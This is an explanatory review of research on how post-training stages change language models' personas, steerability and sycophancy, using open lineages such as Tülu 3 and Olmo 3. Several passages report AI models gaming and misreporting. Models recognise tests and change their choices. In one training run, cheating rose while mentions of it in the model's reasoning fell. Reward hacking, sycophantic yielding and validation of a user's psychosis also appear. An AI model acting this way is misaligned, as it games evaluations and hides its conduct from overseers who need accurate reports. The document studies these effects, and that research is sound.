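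The recovery was so quick that training probably hadn't erased the opposing view. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to choose the trained pole whenever a prompt offered two options, whatever the question. This habit would make them fail both tests even if they had lost no knowledge, and a little training could undo it. Some checkpoints could still argue for the other side in free text, which supports this explanation. Dierking and colleagues don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. They point out that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so training on one may have transferred to the other.

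The multiple-choice scores have another weakness. The base model put 91% to 95% of its probability on the letters A and B, but that share fell below 40% in most of the RLHF setups and close to zero in three of the SFT runs. The free-text results therefore matter more. Each configuration also has only one run.

Each of Dierking and colleagues' runs used between 219 and 254 questions about one dimension, and nearly all the training pushed towards one side. Developers usually train assistants on many kinds of data instead, some with opposing effects, and Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. In the ordinary lineages that Zhou and colleagues tested, post-training often made models respond more strongly to persona attributes.

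The experiment shows that one-sided data can reduce steerability under SFT, DPO and RLHF alike. If a persona becomes harder to elicit after DPO, that alone is poor evidence that DPO itself caused the change, because one-sided examples might have had the same effect under SFT.

Changing the training objective can also help. Dierking and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the mix of views close to a target the developer sets. They prove that the ideal model under this penalty differs from the RLHF one only in how often each view appears, while answers within each view keep the same relative probabilities. The penalty therefore adjusts the mix without removing any views. In a preliminary test with two settings, training rewarded one pole of one dimension while the default on another dimension moved closer to its target.

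### Tracing habits back to Tülu 3's data

Most post-training data wasn't designed to teach a single lesson, so researchers have to find out what models learned from it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) started from odd behaviour in the finished Tülu 3 model and worked backwards to the training data. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, and a model can learn incidental features of a chunk along with its intended lesson.

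The tracing tool TURF first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. Given a strange answer, it identifies the features that make the answer strange and finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are most similar to those features. It then counts the prompt features that occur alongside those descriptions to find the most common ones.

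| Habit of the finished model | Pattern in the SFT data |
|---|---|
| Writes code when a question uses ornate language | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Claims that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 prompts teach the model who made it |
| Denies true facts about inventors | About 250 prompts ask about false inventions, and the answers deny them |
| Ends two-part maths solutions with "I hope it is correct" | Over 100,000 examples contain the phrase |
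| Answers simple questions with a short story | Some examples do the same |

The identity prompts make up about 0.02% of Tülu 3's 940,000 SFT examples, yet they changed the model's answers about its rivals. The habit of responding to certain wording with code could mislead a persona study. If a tester describes an aristocrat in ornate prose and the model replies with code, the tester may conclude that the model can no longer play an aristocrat, when the wording of the prompt caused the reply.

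TURF's counts are only leads, because they don't adjust for how common a prompt feature is in the whole dataset. Murray and colleagues therefore retrained models with different amounts of the suspect data. For the inventor habit, they either removed examples that denied false inventions or added examples that confirmed true ones. Both changes made the models less likely to deny true facts, though they still rejected over 90% of false ones. Removing coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, also lowered the rate of wrong denials, so the habit came from both the invention examples and the broader training to push back.

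The maths phrase was easier to trace. When Murray and colleagues deleted it from the post-training data, the resulting models never used it, so it can't have been left over from pretraining.

Murray and colleagues also followed several habits through Tülu 3 8B's later training stages. DPO and RLVR strengthened some habits and weakened others, but the habits generally survived, and the researchers couldn't find a rule that predicted the changes. So even if a persona first becomes hard to elicit at DPO, the SFT data may be part of the cause. The retraining experiments didn't include full RL pipelines, so they can't show how often this happens.

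Context can also hide a habit. The inventor habit weakened when other exchanges came before the question, even when those exchanges were examples of denial. A persona prompt adds context too, so a habit that a model shows by default may weaken in a steerability test for reasons unrelated to the persona.

### Predicting the effect of preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training a model, what it would learn. They used Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3. Dolci's preference set contains about 260,000 pairs, according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. The prediction tests used Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data, although Ai2 describes the work as an Olmo study.

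The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. Bhalla and colleagues ran both answers in every pair through the model and recorded which features were more active in the preferred one. They predicted that these features would become more common after DPO, then ran DPO to test the prediction.

The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes to broad features of the answers, such as formatting or an assistant-like tone. They explained 58% of the variation in changes tied to one kind of prompt. Many of those prompt groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the results don't show how well the method would predict a model's behaviour under a persona prompt.

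Having found the unwanted changes, Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent them.

| Change after DPO | What happened when they tried to prevent it |
|---|---|
| More compliance with harmful requests | Fairly consistent improvement in four models, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B |
| More invented links on sensitive topics | A reliable but partial reduction |
| Flattery in answers to nonsensical physics questions | No reliable reduction |
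| Enthusiasm for an odd genre of fan fiction | No reliable reduction |
| Better recognition of which benchmark a question came from | No reliable reduction |

They traced the loss of safeguards partly to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The most reliable remedy was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

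$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. In the tilting formula, this cancels the advantage that the concept had given an answer.

The same method strengthens a trait when its sign is reversed, and Bhalla and colleagues used it this way to make a model more playful. As they increased the strength of the correction, playfulness grew steadily and general ability fell roughly linearly. This shows that the objective can change a model's character even when the preference data stay the same.

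They also showed that the data alone can cause such a change. In a separate test, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and created new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, so that the favoured answers showed a chosen trait. Changes of this kind were enough to produce cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence.

The fan fiction was harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues filtered matching examples out of the DPO data, but DPO still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They suggest that related DPO examples amplified something the model had already learned. If so, removing data from the stage where a change appears may not be enough.

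The safety fix could also make a model less willing to play fictional villains. Goodfire found that the pairs responsible for the safety problem often placed the request in a fictional setting, and the fix trains the model to refuse such requests. The published tests cover refusals and general ability, so they wouldn't detect this side effect.

### The limits of tracing

Persona vectors offer a more direct way to search preference data for the source of a character trait. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* extends them to arbitrary behaviours and to DPO. It starts from prompts that the OLMo 2 7B SFT and DPO checkpoints answer differently and represents the difference as a vector. A researcher could compare a vector for cruelty with each preference pair to find the pairs that discourage cruelty.

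Every change has a most influential example, even if that example explains little. *Where do LLM values come from* describes a case in which Olmo learned to validate a user's psychosis. The most influential preference pair favoured going along with a request, as one would expect, and the least influential favoured refusal. Ranking the pairs by influence doesn't explain why the first kind outweighed the second.

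Training on parts of a dataset gives a better idea of its overall effect. In the same work, the researchers trained on only the half of a dataset that matched the overall change in the model's values, and the change became larger even with fewer examples. When they used only the opposing half, the changes were smaller. A random 1% of a dataset also predicted changes in values about as well as the whole dataset, which suggests that the signal was spread through the data.

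In Tülu 3, a few hundred identity prompts are responsible for a specific habit. A missing persona could also be caused by a few examples, or its cause could be spread across the training data. If Marks and colleagues are right about persona selection, every helpful answer is evidence for the Assistant, even an answer about spreadsheets. Deleting the examples that mention cruelty would then do little to restore a cruel character. Any deletion experiment therefore needs a control that removes the same number of random examples.

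### How much identically trained models differ

The random seed sets choices such as the order of the training examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much seeds matter. The study started from 1B base models pretrained on 25 different data mixtures, with three models per mixture that differed only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues then put each base model through the SFT and DPO stages of the OLMo 2 1B recipe twice, with the examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models.

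They measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt in a shared set of harmful requests, then correlated these failure rates for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' failure rates followed the same pattern across the prompts.

| What two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, with a different post-training seed | 0.984 |
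| The same pretraining data, with a different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and a different pretraining seed | 0.779 |

These figures include a correction for sampling noise that a persona study could also use. Each rate comes from only 20 answers, so even two identical models would not agree perfectly. The correction divides the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}$, where each $\rho$ is one model's reliability, the estimated correlation between its results and those from a repeat of the same test. For example, if two models correlate at 0.72 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.9.

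For these models, the order of the post-training examples had little effect on the pattern of refusals. The particular pretraining run had a much larger effect, even with the same data. This supports comparing stages within a lineage, because all the checkpoints share one pretraining run, but a result from one base model may not apply to another.

Two models' refusal rates can have a correlation of 1 even if one model refuses every prompt 5 percentage points more often than the other. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared average refusal rates. When they ranked two pretraining mixtures using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. The standard error of a mixture's estimated average was 3.44 percentage points with a single model and 1.99 with three pretraining runs.

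The difference between two single models has a larger standard error, about $3.44 \times \sqrt{2} = 4.9$ points, so a 5-point gap between two models with different pretraining data could easily be chance. The error should be smaller when two versions of one post-training stage start from the same checkpoint, but nobody has measured it for personas. Refusal results from a 1B model are at best a rough guide to how a 7B model plays a character.

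### Rebuilding missing checkpoints

Public code and data also let researchers recreate checkpoints that the developer didn't publish. Early SFT is an obvious place to start, because Dierking and colleagues saw defaults change within a small fraction of the first epoch. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of weights on Hugging Face, the group cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 steps of Olmo 3 32B's Think SFT with Ai2's code, data and original data order. They saved the model at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They wanted to trace when the model starts to mention that it may be in a test, but anyone can run persona tests on the same weights.

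A persona study could space its checkpoints more widely as training goes on. Dierking and colleagues saved theirs at steps 16, 28, 48, 83, 144 and so on, each about 1.7 times the previous one. This schedule captures a sudden early change and avoids storing many nearly identical models from later in the run.

A rebuilt checkpoint comes from a new run, so it may not match the original. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed on different hardware, the resulting models were only slightly closer to the original models than models trained with a new seed were. Two SFT runs that start from the same weights have much less room to diverge in a hundred steps. Even so, a researcher should continue the rerun to the nearest published checkpoint and compare the two on the persona tests. If the results differ, the rebuilt checkpoints show what the recipe can do but not what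 happened in the original run.

### A worked design: swap one dataset

In Olmo 3 Instruct, vectors for the evil trait had less effect after DPO, possibly because the preferred answers in the DPO pairs are warmer than the rejected ones. A researcher can test this by changing the tone of one dataset and rerunning DPO.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave OLMo 2 1B small quirks, such as a tendency to mention Italian food, by altering about 1.2% to 2.4% of the preference data and rerunning DPO from the public SFT checkpoint. It compared this method with fine-tuning the existing DPO checkpoint. According to its subtitle, what interpretability methods find "strongly depends on training methodology", so the design below also reruns the whole DPO stage.

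1. **Choose the dataset.** Ettinger and colleagues list the source of every prompt in Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT and DPO data. One of them, Self-Talk, consists of 5,000 synthetic conversations with several turns, or about 2% of the pairs. It appears in the DPO data but not in the SFT data, so the model hasn't already learned from it. (The set called Persona Precise IF looks more relevant, but Tülu 3's developers used personas to vary the prompts, not to train role-play.)

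2. **Make three versions.** The original version stays as it is. In the matched version, a language model rewrites both answers in each pair in the same neutral tone and keeps their content, so DPO can't reward a difference in tone. In the control version, the same model rewrites both answers but keeps their original tones. The control shows whether rewriting has an effect of its own. Answer lengths should stay about the same, because Ai2 adjusted the preference data to discourage long answers.

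3. **Keep the method fixed.** Start every run from the Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT checkpoint and use Ai2's DPO code, settings and remaining data. Train each version with the same five seeds, for 15 runs in total. Put each rewritten pair in the same position as the original, so that runs with the same seed differ only in the wording of those pairs.

4. **Choose the main measure in advance.** This might be how often the model convincingly plays a cruel landlord in free text. Test a harmless character and general ability as well, since a model that has become worse at everything may also play the landlord badly.

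5. **Check the reproduction.** The runs on the original data should score close to Ai2's own DPO checkpoint. If they don't, something in the setup differs from Ai2's, and the researcher needs to find it before interpreting the other runs.

Suppose the SFT checkpoint plays the landlord convincingly in 62% of attempts, and the 15 DPO runs give these invented results.

| Seed | Original | Control | Matched tone | Matched minus control |
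|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 42% | 49% | 7 |
| 2 | 44% | 43% | 50% | 7 |
| 3 | 39% | 41% | 48% | 7 |
| 4 | 43% | 42% | 47% | 5 |
| 5 | 40% | 42% | 51% | 9 |
| Average | 41.4% | 42.0% | 49.0% | 7.0 |

Matching the tone raises the score by 7 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 9. Rewriting by itself changes the score by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between seeds. DPO on the original data lowered the score by about 21 points, so the tone of this one dataset would explain about a third of the loss. A real effect from 2% of the pairs would probably be smaller, and five seeds might not be enough to detect it.

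If the matched runs scored no higher than the controls, that would be evidence that tone in Self-Talk is not an important cause, though tone in the other 98% of the data could still be one. The next step would be to use a persona vector to find the dataset with the largest difference between preferred and rejected answers, and repeat the swap on that dataset.

To test whether the training method caused the change, the researcher would keep the original data but use SFT on the preferred answers alone. If the landlord character fades about as much as under DPO, DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected answers isn't necessary for the fading. The comparison is fair only if both methods change the model by a similar amount, so it is best to compare whole training curves instead of only the final checkpoints. All of these runs start from the same pretrained model, so the researcher would then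 need to repeat the whole swap on another base model, such as Llama 3.1 8B after training on Olmo's SFT data.

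## What can be learned from a finished model alone

Most of the methods described so far need checkpoints, weights or data that commercial developers keep private, so someone with only API access to Claude, GPT or Gemini can't use them.

### The measurements that endpoint access blocks

| Missing piece | What the tester can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Measure any change, or find out whether the model ever had a character |
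| Earlier stages | Attribute a change to SFT, DPO or RL |
| Training data | Trace a trait to its examples, or check whether the test prompts were in the training set |
| Activations | Extract persona vectors, steer, or look for a character that no longer appears in the answers |
| Log-probabilities | Detect small persona effects cheaply, or compute the branching factor |
| A fixed version | Repeat a result months later |
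| Control of the surrounding system | Distinguish the model's own refusal from a filter's |

Downloading the weights of a finished model fills the last four gaps but not the first three.

Some interfaces return log-probabilities for the likeliest tokens, but many return only text. The tester then has to estimate the log-odds by sampling. If the model picks an answer with probability $p$, the standard error of the log-odds after $n$ replies is roughly

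$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

Estimating the log-odds between two answers with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 sampled replies if the model is split evenly, and about 10,000 if it picks the same answer 99% of the time. DPO tends to make models favor one answer more strongly, which increases the number of replies needed. With access to the model's probabilities, one pass is enough.

The system around a model causes subtler problems. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company filters some API inputs and puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before every system prompt, so even a test "with no persona" includes that reminder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answers instead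 and the user gets a notice. A tester who asks Fable 5 to play a hacker might therefore end up scoring Opus. Anthropic also changed one of these safeguards within two days of publishing the card, so the same prompt could get different responses within a week even if the weights stayed the same.

### Two histories behind one score

Suppose two finished models each play a gangster convincingly in 30% of attempts. The stages behind them, with invented numbers, might look like this.

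| | Base | SFT | DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 34% | 32% | 31% | 30% |
| Model Q | 92% | 88% | 27% | 30% |

Someone who can query only the finished versions of Model P and Model Q sees the same 30% score for playing gangsters. But Model P never played them well, perhaps because its developer filtered crime fiction out of the pretraining text, while Model Q lost most of the character during DPO. Improving P would probably mean changing its pretraining data, whereas work on Q should start with the preference pairs.

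Stronger prompts may distinguish P from Q. If a few pages of gangster dialogue raise Q's score to 85% and leave P's at 30%, Q evidently kept the character. But if both scores stay at 30%, the tester can't tell whether Q has lost the character or the prompts were too weak.

Two models can also have the same average but fail in different ways. P might fail about equally often in every kind of scene, while Q plays a gangster well at a card table but refuses whenever the scene involves a threat.

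### The same amount of sycophancy, triggered by different questions

Huang and Cai have the best evidence on how much is lost in averages, because they analysed their sycophancy test story by story across 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages. They write the model's first verdict on each story themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so every checkpoint starts from the same position when the user presses it.

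The amount of yielding is how much more likely the model is to abandon this verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark, averaged over all 240 stories. The pattern, called an item map, is the list of 240 separate effects, one per story.

In one story, someone deliberately bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed, the probability that Hermes 3 8B would abandon its verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

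Most lineages already yielded before post-training, and the amount of yielding then changed by a median of only 0.11, up in some lineages and down in others. But the finished model's pattern of yielding mostly formed during post-training.

To measure this, Huang and Cai tried to predict each finished model's pattern from an earlier checkpoint or a related model. They first used only how that source answers when nobody presses it, since some verdicts are shaky anyway. Then they added the source's own pattern of yielding and computed

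$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the pattern}}{\text{squared error without it}}$$

on stories that they had left out of the fitting. If adding the pattern lowers the error from 200 to 30, $I$ is 0.85.

When the pressure is a stated opinion, using Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint as the source removes 85% of the remaining error in predictions for the model, while using a sibling from the same Llama base removes 19%. The next table pools 13 kinds of pressing remark, which makes the predictions for Tülu 3 8B somewhat worse.

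| Finished model | Error removed by the base | By the best sibling | By its own DPO checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 1% | 7% | 78% |
| Tülu 3 70B | −1% | 29% | 97% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 9% | 10% | 92% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4% | 8% | 91% |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, mathematics | 94% | 91% | – |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero, instruction-following | 33% | 70% | – |

The high figures in the DPO column are not very surprising, because DPO is the last stage before RLVR, and RLVR left the pattern largely unchanged in most of these lineages. The low figures for the base and sibling models matter more here, because these are the substitutes a tester is likely to have when the real stages are private. Adding a readout of activations improved predictions from the Olmo 3 and Llama siblings and bases by up to 26 percentage points, but none of them predicted the final model better than its own DPO checkpoint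 did.

OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern during RLVR, and SmolLM3, K2-Horizon and Apertus v1.5 acquired theirs in their last stages. The five RL-Zero models, which had no SFT or DPO, are a different kind of exception. For these models, the base removes 33% to 94% of the error under role labels and 5% to 76% under the chat template, so even what they inherit from the base depends partly on the format.

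Huang and Cai's confidence intervals cover variation between stories but not between training runs, so two runs of the Tülu recipe could in principle differ as much as Tülu and Hermes do. The refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues make this unlikely. In those experiments, models from one base kept almost the same pattern of refusals when only the post-training seed changed, though the models had only 1B parameters.

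The pattern is useful in auditing. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of stories on which the finished model's written replies yielded most. Of the stories picked using the DPO checkpoint, 90% were in that group, compared with 50% for a sibling and 20% for a random choice. Picking the stories on which the model changed its verdict most without pressure found none of them. An auditor could test the finished model on all 240 stories, so an earlier stage is more useful when there are too many possible questions to run.

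### How far sycophancy resembles steerability

Sycophancy and steerability both concern how much words in the prompt change a model's answer. A persona study could copy the whole design, replacing stories with roles. For example, a researcher could measure how well Tülu 3 8B plays each of the 275 roles from the Assistant Axis study, then check whether its DPO checkpoint is a better predictor than Hermes 3 of which roles it plays poorly.

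Until someone runs that experiment, the sycophancy results are only an analogy. Sycophancy is a single trait of a model's default behaviour, so measuring it doesn't show the range of characters the model can play. Developers also usually train models to resist a user's mistaken opinion but follow a user's instructions, so training could make a model less sycophantic and more willing to play a character on request. Finally, the sycophancy test needs only a one-word answer, "wrong" or "acceptable", whereas staying in character takes a whole conversation.

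Persona effects also seem to depend more on the base model than the pattern of yielding does. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied each base model's persona effects by a single factor, the result accounted for 62% to 79% of the squared size of the effects after training. Another model's effects, used directly, accounted for a median of 47%. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because Huang and Cai first remove whatever the unpressured answers explain. Some persona effects are also so obvious that any competent model will share them, such as a risk-taker being keener to open a restaurant. Still, if a base model predicts two-thirds of the persona effects, post-training probably doesn't rewrite them from scratch. The sycophancy results may therefore exaggerate how much a tester loses without the earlier stages.

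### Tests that work on closed models

Access to the finished model is enough for much persona research. A tester can sample from it to measure all three kinds of behaviour in the pirate example: the default, the response to a one-line instruction and the response to the best available prompt.

These tests also cover the system that people use, including its hidden instructions, filters and changes of model. A careful stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 7B can't show how Claude will behave when a novelist asks for a villain. Question-by-question designs also work on finished models. Huang and Cai mention a companion paper, by Huang and Zhang, that uses the same kind of test on eleven closed frontier models and varies the wording of the pushback and the format of the answer.

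Comparing successive versions of a commercial model is the nearest substitute for comparing training stages. Both versions need to be tested in the same week and with the same prompts, because rewording a prompt can also change persona effects. Even a matched comparison shows only that something changed between releases, because the developer may have replaced the base model, the data and the methods at once.

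Some finished models also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by reading its models' internal states during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for the earlier Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A persona tester with only endpoint access can't measure this awareness, so the best precaution is to write prompts that look like ordinary requests for fiction or advice.

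Some companies let customers fine-tune their closed models. Dierking and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 mini. A tester can save the model before and after each round of fine-tuning, creating a short series of checkpoints that starts with the finished model. This series shows how an existing assistant narrows further, but not how the model became an assistant.

Fine-tuning can also provide evidence about Models P and Q. The tester trains copies of each on 10, 30 and 100 examples of gangster dialogue, and other copies on the same numbers of examples of a newly invented character with an equally distinctive manner. The invented character serves as a comparison because a capable model can learn almost any voice from enough examples. If Q learns the gangster from 10 examples but needs 100 for the invented character, it probably had the gangster before this fine-tuning. That result would only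 be suggestive, since gangsters may just be easier to learn.

### A training run inside Google

Some changes leave almost no trace that an outsider could interpret. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

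Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

For example, if the model cheated 100 times in a sample from the start of training, and cheating then grew in line with those features to 126 times, silent cheats would rise from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones would fall from 89 to 80. The model would use fewer suspicious words mostly because it wrote less about each cheat, even though it cheated more often.

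To work this out, Google needed data from the beginning and end of the run, including the reasoning, and needed to know that training had acted on that reasoning. It also needed a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. In that run, the talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. Someone with only the last checkpoint would find few suspicious words in its reasoning and might well conclude that the model seldom cheats.

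Character can change in the same way. A developer who penalised every hostile sentence in a model's reasoning could end up with a model that reasons politely but acts as ruthlessly as before. Olmo 3 Think's intermediate RL checkpoints would let an outsider check whether reasoning and behaviour diverge like this, because anyone can read the model's reasoning at each checkpoint.

### Results by training stage in developers' reports

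Developers have these checkpoints, so they could publish persona results for each stage without releasing any weights. In 2026 they published fragments.

Anthropic's June card, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, uses the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. One exception is a section on grader awareness (the model's reasoning about how a task will be scored), which Anthropic found increased during training. The card describes post-training in a single sentence, as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in Claude's constitution.

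Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview follows the same rule but discusses some behaviour of earlier snapshots and has a section on how post-training affected transgressive actions. The commentator akulakov writes in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that post-training increased reward hacking and overeagerness and slightly reduced deception. If that summary is right, this is the kind of before-and-after result that persona research needs, though it treats all of post-training as one step.

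Anthropic also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some or all of the safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes one such result, on planning covert influence operations. A helpful-only version is more like a parallel variant of the released model than an earlier stage of it. This could make it even more useful for studying personas. Asking both versions to play the same cruel landlord would isolate much of how safety training changes the way a model plays villains, but the public can't run that comparison.

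Google DeepMind's informal post *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* is the most informative disclosure about training stages. The post compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only models scored much like the production ones on all the tests, which covered harmful requests, moral dilemmas, awareness of being tested, cheating on coding tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. Google DeepMind concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together, but warns against assuming the same of other model families or later versions of Gemini.

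One reader of the post asked how the pretrained models score without SFT, which we need to know before crediting SFT. Another suggested that Google's later safety training may be weak. Huang and Cai's work adds a third reason for caution, since two models with the same average can fail on different questions. So similar scores for the SFT-only and production models don't establish that later training left the pattern unchanged.

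None of these documents follows one set of character tests from the base model through every stage, but they still improve on the Grok 4 Fast card, in which xAI ran every evaluation on one near-final checkpoint. Outsiders also have to take arguments about training on trust. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's specific training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment, but the public version is redacted.

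Closer cooperation between developers and outside researchers could help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. Apollo, an independent evaluator, has also announced a pilot with OpenAI towards what it calls embedded evaluations. If such arrangements give outside researchers access to intermediate checkpoints, those researchers could run persona tests at each stage and publish the scores while the weights stay private.

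### From open models to frontier models

Open lineages are useful for understanding commercial assistants only if the two narrow in similar ways. They differ in age. The newest fully open model in Lambert's October 2026 list of key research models is Olmo 3, from November 2025. The differences in size and training probably matter more.

Even within open model families, results change with size. In OLMo 2, the pattern of yielding forms mostly at SFT in the 1B, 7B and 13B models but during RLVR in the 32B model, so extrapolating from the three smaller models would give the wrong stage for the largest. Huang and Cai also estimated how much a model's second verdict depends on the user's opinion and how much on the verdict the model reaches alone. The user's opinion had more weight at every Olmo 3 7B checkpoint they analysed, but the model's own verdict had more weight in the two finished 32B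 models. If larger models also hold on to their default character more firmly, a 7B study would underestimate how hard a frontier assistant is to steer. Larger models might instead be better at working out what a persona requires. There is little evidence for either possibility.

The amount of RL is harder to compare. Ai2's extension of the Olmo 3 32B Think run took about 113,000 GPU-hours, and the Claude cards contain no equivalent figure. RLVR had little effect on the variety of answers in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 Think, but that may not hold for a run many times as long. Developers have reported different effects from further training. Later training barely changed Gemini's average safety scores, whereas grader awareness rose during the training of Mythos 5.

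Frontier developers also train models as agents, which write code and use tools over many steps. Olmo 3 Instruct has some training in calling functions, but its RL is mostly short tasks that a program or another model can score. Anthropic measured grader awareness in coding environments and found less of it in deployment settings, so an agent's habits may differ from its behaviour in a chat. Nearly all persona tests on open checkpoints are conversations. A test closer to how frontier models are trained would put the persona inside a task, for example by telling a coding agent to act as a cautious accountant and checking whether it still deletes files without asking.

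The last difference is intent. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues point out in *Open Character Training* (2025) that Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately shape their assistants' personalities, while open recipes still aim at general helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Any narrowing towards one character is therefore largely a side effect in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whereas part of it is intended in Claude.

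### Adding a character stage to an open lineage

Maiya and colleagues published a three-step method that can supply the missing stage. They applied it to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and malicious assistants.

1. **Write a constitution.** This is a list of about ten first-person statements. One from the humorous persona describes a fondness for gentle teasing.
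2. **Distil the character with DPO.** A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. These answers are the preferred ones. The rejected ones come from the model in training, which answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution.
3. **Train on introspection.** The model from step 2 writes 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a biography of itself, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. It then goes through SFT on all 12,000 texts.

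To measure the effect, Maiya and colleagues gave each model a choice of two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model guessed the choice from the answer. They used 25,000 such answers to compute an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players, for each trait. The ratings spread out after character training, so the models' preferences had become stronger. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. This suggests that a shared constitution can override much of the difference between three developers' models.

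The trained characters were also harder to dislodge with adversarial prompts than characters set by a system prompt or by steering activations. This is an advantage for developers, but in a study of narrowing it may count as a loss of steerability if the model also resists ordinary requests to play someone else. The trait ratings don't show whether it does, because a model may rank cruelty last when it chooses freely and still play a cruel character on request.

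A staged study could find out by adding this method to the end of Tülu 3 8B's training. The researcher would train one copy with the loving constitution, one with the sarcastic constitution, and a control copy whose teacher has no constitution, saving a checkpoint of each after distillation and another after introspection. The public models from Maiya and colleagues don't separate these two steps, because each released adapter (a small set of added weights that holds the training) merges them. The researcher would then run the same persona tests on the new checkpoints as on the earlier SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints.

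Suppose the finished Tülu model plays a cruel landlord in 50% of attempts, the control in 48%, the loving copy in 20% and the sarcastic copy in 47%. The loss would then come from the kindness of the character rather than from the character stage itself. If the loving and sarcastic copies both fell to 20%, training in any strong personality might make a model play other characters less often. Either result would apply most directly to a character stage at the end of training. A company that mixes character data into SFT, DPO and RL could get a different result.
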